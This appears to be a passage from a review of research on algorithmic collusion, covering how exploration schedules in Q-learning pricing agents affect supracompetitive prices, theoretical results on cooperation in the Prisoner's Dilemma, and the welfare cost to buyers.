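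This method can leave a seller undervaluing a price indefinitely. Suppose the seller tries a price of 1.5 while its rival charges 1.3. It sells nothing, so its estimate of the value of charging 1.5 falls. If the rival later charges 1.8, a price of 1.5 would be very profitable, but without random exploration the seller may never try it again.

Calvano and colleagues compared random exploration that fades over time with optimistic starting values and no random exploration. In their market, products were identical, the unit cost was 1 and customers would pay up to 2. With fading random exploration, sellers without memory almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic starting values, they charged much more. When sellers had memory and gave enough weight to future profit, those using random exploration earned more than 80% of monopoly profit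 and punished forced price cuts.

That comparison used only one decay rate, so it shows the effect of the kind of exploration more clearly than that of the speed of decay. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) provide some indirect evidence on speed. Their softmax sellers kept prices high even without memory, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that the temperature fell too fast for the sellers to learn properly.

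Updating the estimates for all prices at once also helps sellers notice profitable cuts. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this leads to competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues agree that it makes accidental high prices less likely, but say that real collusion still emerges where it is feasible.

Den Boer and colleagues also object to the forced-cut test, because strategies that are not in equilibrium can produce the same pattern. In their example, each seller can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. If seller 1 cuts its price alone, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. This looks like punishment and makes the cut unprofitable. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 cuts alone, so seller 2 could undercut forever and earn 9% more.

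Another check by Calvano and colleagues would detect this case. They calculated how much each seller could have gained by switching to its best response, and the average shortfall in the main example was only 0.2%. In the half of sessions where both strategies were exact best responses, the average profit gain was still 85%. Sellers in those sessions had no profitable price cut available, so the rival's reaction must have made the high price worth keeping. In the other sessions, at least one seller could have earned more by switching, though usually only a little more.

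### Collusive equilibria that appear as exploration fades

With only two prices, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and den Boer and colleagues could calculate every equilibrium. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

Always charging the low price is an equilibrium at every exploration rate. Grim trigger, in which a seller charges the high price until anyone cuts and the low price from then on, becomes an equilibrium only at exploration rates below about 52%. Win-stay, lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise, becomes one below 29%. Two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift can recover from an accidental cut, because both charge the low price once and then return to the high one.

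The sellers leave the competitive equilibrium by chance, whereas in the Stag Hunt a fold forces the players out of their equilibrium. To learn that the high price is worth keeping, both sellers have to try it at the same time, usually more than once. When win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, the probability that both explore and pick the high price is 2.1% per period. With a decay rate of 0.0001, this probability falls to 0.008% by period 40,000. Collusion therefore has limited time to start, and faster decay shortens that time.

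| Decay rate $\beta$ | Period in which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

Slower decay produced more collusion here, up to a point, but many runs still ended outside any equilibrium. In another set of 1,000 runs at a decay rate of 0.0001, 41% of pairs ended at win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% at grim trigger; 3.6% at always charging the low price; and 53% at something else. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, more than the collusive equilibria can account for, so punishment and incomplete learning both contributed to high prices.

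Den Boer and colleagues also tried starting exploration at 29% and letting it decay at the same rate. This removed the early period in which win-stay, lose-shift is not yet an equilibrium and left the rest of the schedule unchanged. The share of pairs that ended at win-stay, lose-shift fell from 41% to about 36%. The difference is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence that early exploration affects the outcome.

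### What theorists have proved

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that defection is always the stochastically stable outcome for Q-learners without memory under epsilon-greedy exploration. Leaving the most stable defecting state requires both agents to explore at once, whereas a single exploratory choice can start to undermine cooperation.

Under softmax, the answer depends on the payoffs and the learning rate. Let $R$ be the payoff when both cooperate, $P$ the payoff when both defect, and $S$ the payoff from cooperating alone. For two agents with the same learning rate $\alpha$ and temperature, cooperation is selected if

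$$2\sum_{l=1}^{z}(P-q_l) < R-P, \qquad q_l = R-(1-\alpha)^{l-1}(R-S)$$

Here $q_l$ is the estimated value of cooperation before the agents try it together for the $l$th time, and $z$ is the number of joint trials they need before cooperation looks at least as good as defection. The left side measures how unlikely those trials are, and the right side measures how unlikely a cooperating agent is to try defection.

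Suppose $R$ is 10, $P$ is 2 and $S$ is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, three joint trials are enough. The left side is then 6.2 and the right side is 8, so the agents end up cooperating. At a learning rate of 0.05, they need five trials, which raises the left side to 10.5, and they end up defecting. Memoryless agents can therefore learn to cooperate even though they cannot punish anyone. But in den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, the first trial alone makes the left side 0.21, compared with 0.115 on the right, so sellers without memory would end up at the low price at any learning rate.

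*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) describes stochastically stable outcomes as the limit when agents stop experimenting after exploring enough. The exponential schedules in pricing simulations reduce exploration too quickly for this limit to apply, so sellers can remain at outcomes that are not stochastically stable.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study agents that remember the last round and share one table of Q-values. They prove that such agents can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift without exploration if the starting Q-values are suitably optimistic.

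At first the agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards what it actually earns. Once it drops below the optimistic estimate for cooperating, they try cooperation. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until continuing to cooperate looks better. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the same happens with high probability when the exploration rate is constant and small and the learning rate is low enough. In their simulations, exploring 20% of the time prevented cooperation.

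Decaying exploration can give agents optimistic starting values. Bertrand and colleagues suggest taking these values from agents who choose at random. Constant defection is the only equilibrium under random play, but a random partner cooperates half the time, so the agents learn to expect a higher payoff than mutual defection gives. In an experiment that began this way, neural network agents whose exploration then fell from 50% to 1% learned the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

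The proof relies on the shared table, which real competitors wouldn't have. According to Bertrand and colleagues, simulated agents with separate tables switch between strategies but still mostly play win-stay, lose-shift. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) also derives which strategies are stable, given how much the agents explore and how heavily they weight future rewards.

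### Would a seller choose this schedule?

The simulations give both sellers the same schedule, but competing firms choose their own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning settings as a game between the firms' designers. Decaying exploration is not a best response. The only symmetric pure equilibrium uses fixed settings and leads to noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. The paper concludes that collusion under decaying exploration should not count as tacit collusion, which involves no agreement.

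The profits from collusion may also come too late to matter. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that if a seller discounts profit by 5% per period, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of its discounted total. Until then, sellers using Calvano and colleagues' exploration schedules price almost entirely at random. On their price grid, random pricing earns 0.280 per period, 26% more than competitive pricing, because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. On a grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 23% less than competitive pricing.

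More patient sellers would value later profits more, but in the two-price game the share of collusive equilibria approached zero as patience approached its maximum. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs before using them. Re-matched sellers recovered quickly, which gives this some support, but they had all trained on the same schedule in the same market.

In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that so much similarity between competitors suggests an explicit agreement. They see little reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that firms design to collude or use to carry out a cartel agreement.

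### Sellers, buyers and total welfare

High prices affect buyers the same way whether they result from punishment or incomplete learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level. The cause matters more for how long high prices last, because if they result from incomplete learning, a better algorithm could gain by undercutting them.

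The demand formula in Calvano and colleagues' market also gives the buyers' surplus, which is how much buyers value the products beyond what they pay:

$$\mu\ln\Big(1+\sum_i e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is seller $i$'s price, $a = 2$ is product quality and $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products are. The table gives the surplus per period for a market with one potential buyer. The row for trained sellers uses the common price that would produce a profit gain of 85%.

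| Situation | Average price | Both sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pricing | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Random pricing, at the start | 1.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Trained sellers | 1.77 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| Monopoly pricing | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Compared with competitive pricing, trained sellers gain 0.19 and buyers lose 0.26. Total welfare falls by about 6%, because some customers who would have bought at the competitive price no longer do.

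The random prices at the start already hurt buyers. As exploration fades, sellers gain about 0.08 more and buyers lose about the same amount, so total welfare hardly changes. Measuring only total welfare during training would miss most of the harm to buyers.

More exploration could protect buyers if it kept sellers from colluding. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes a 2024 analysis in which enough epsilon-greedy exploration eliminated collusion. Abada and Lambin find that a regulator may be able to improve the outcome by intervening while the algorithms learn. If both sellers permanently chose random prices 10% of the time and otherwise charged the competitive price, buyers' surplus would be about 0.70, slightly less than under competitive pricing and far more than the 0.45 they get from trained sellers.
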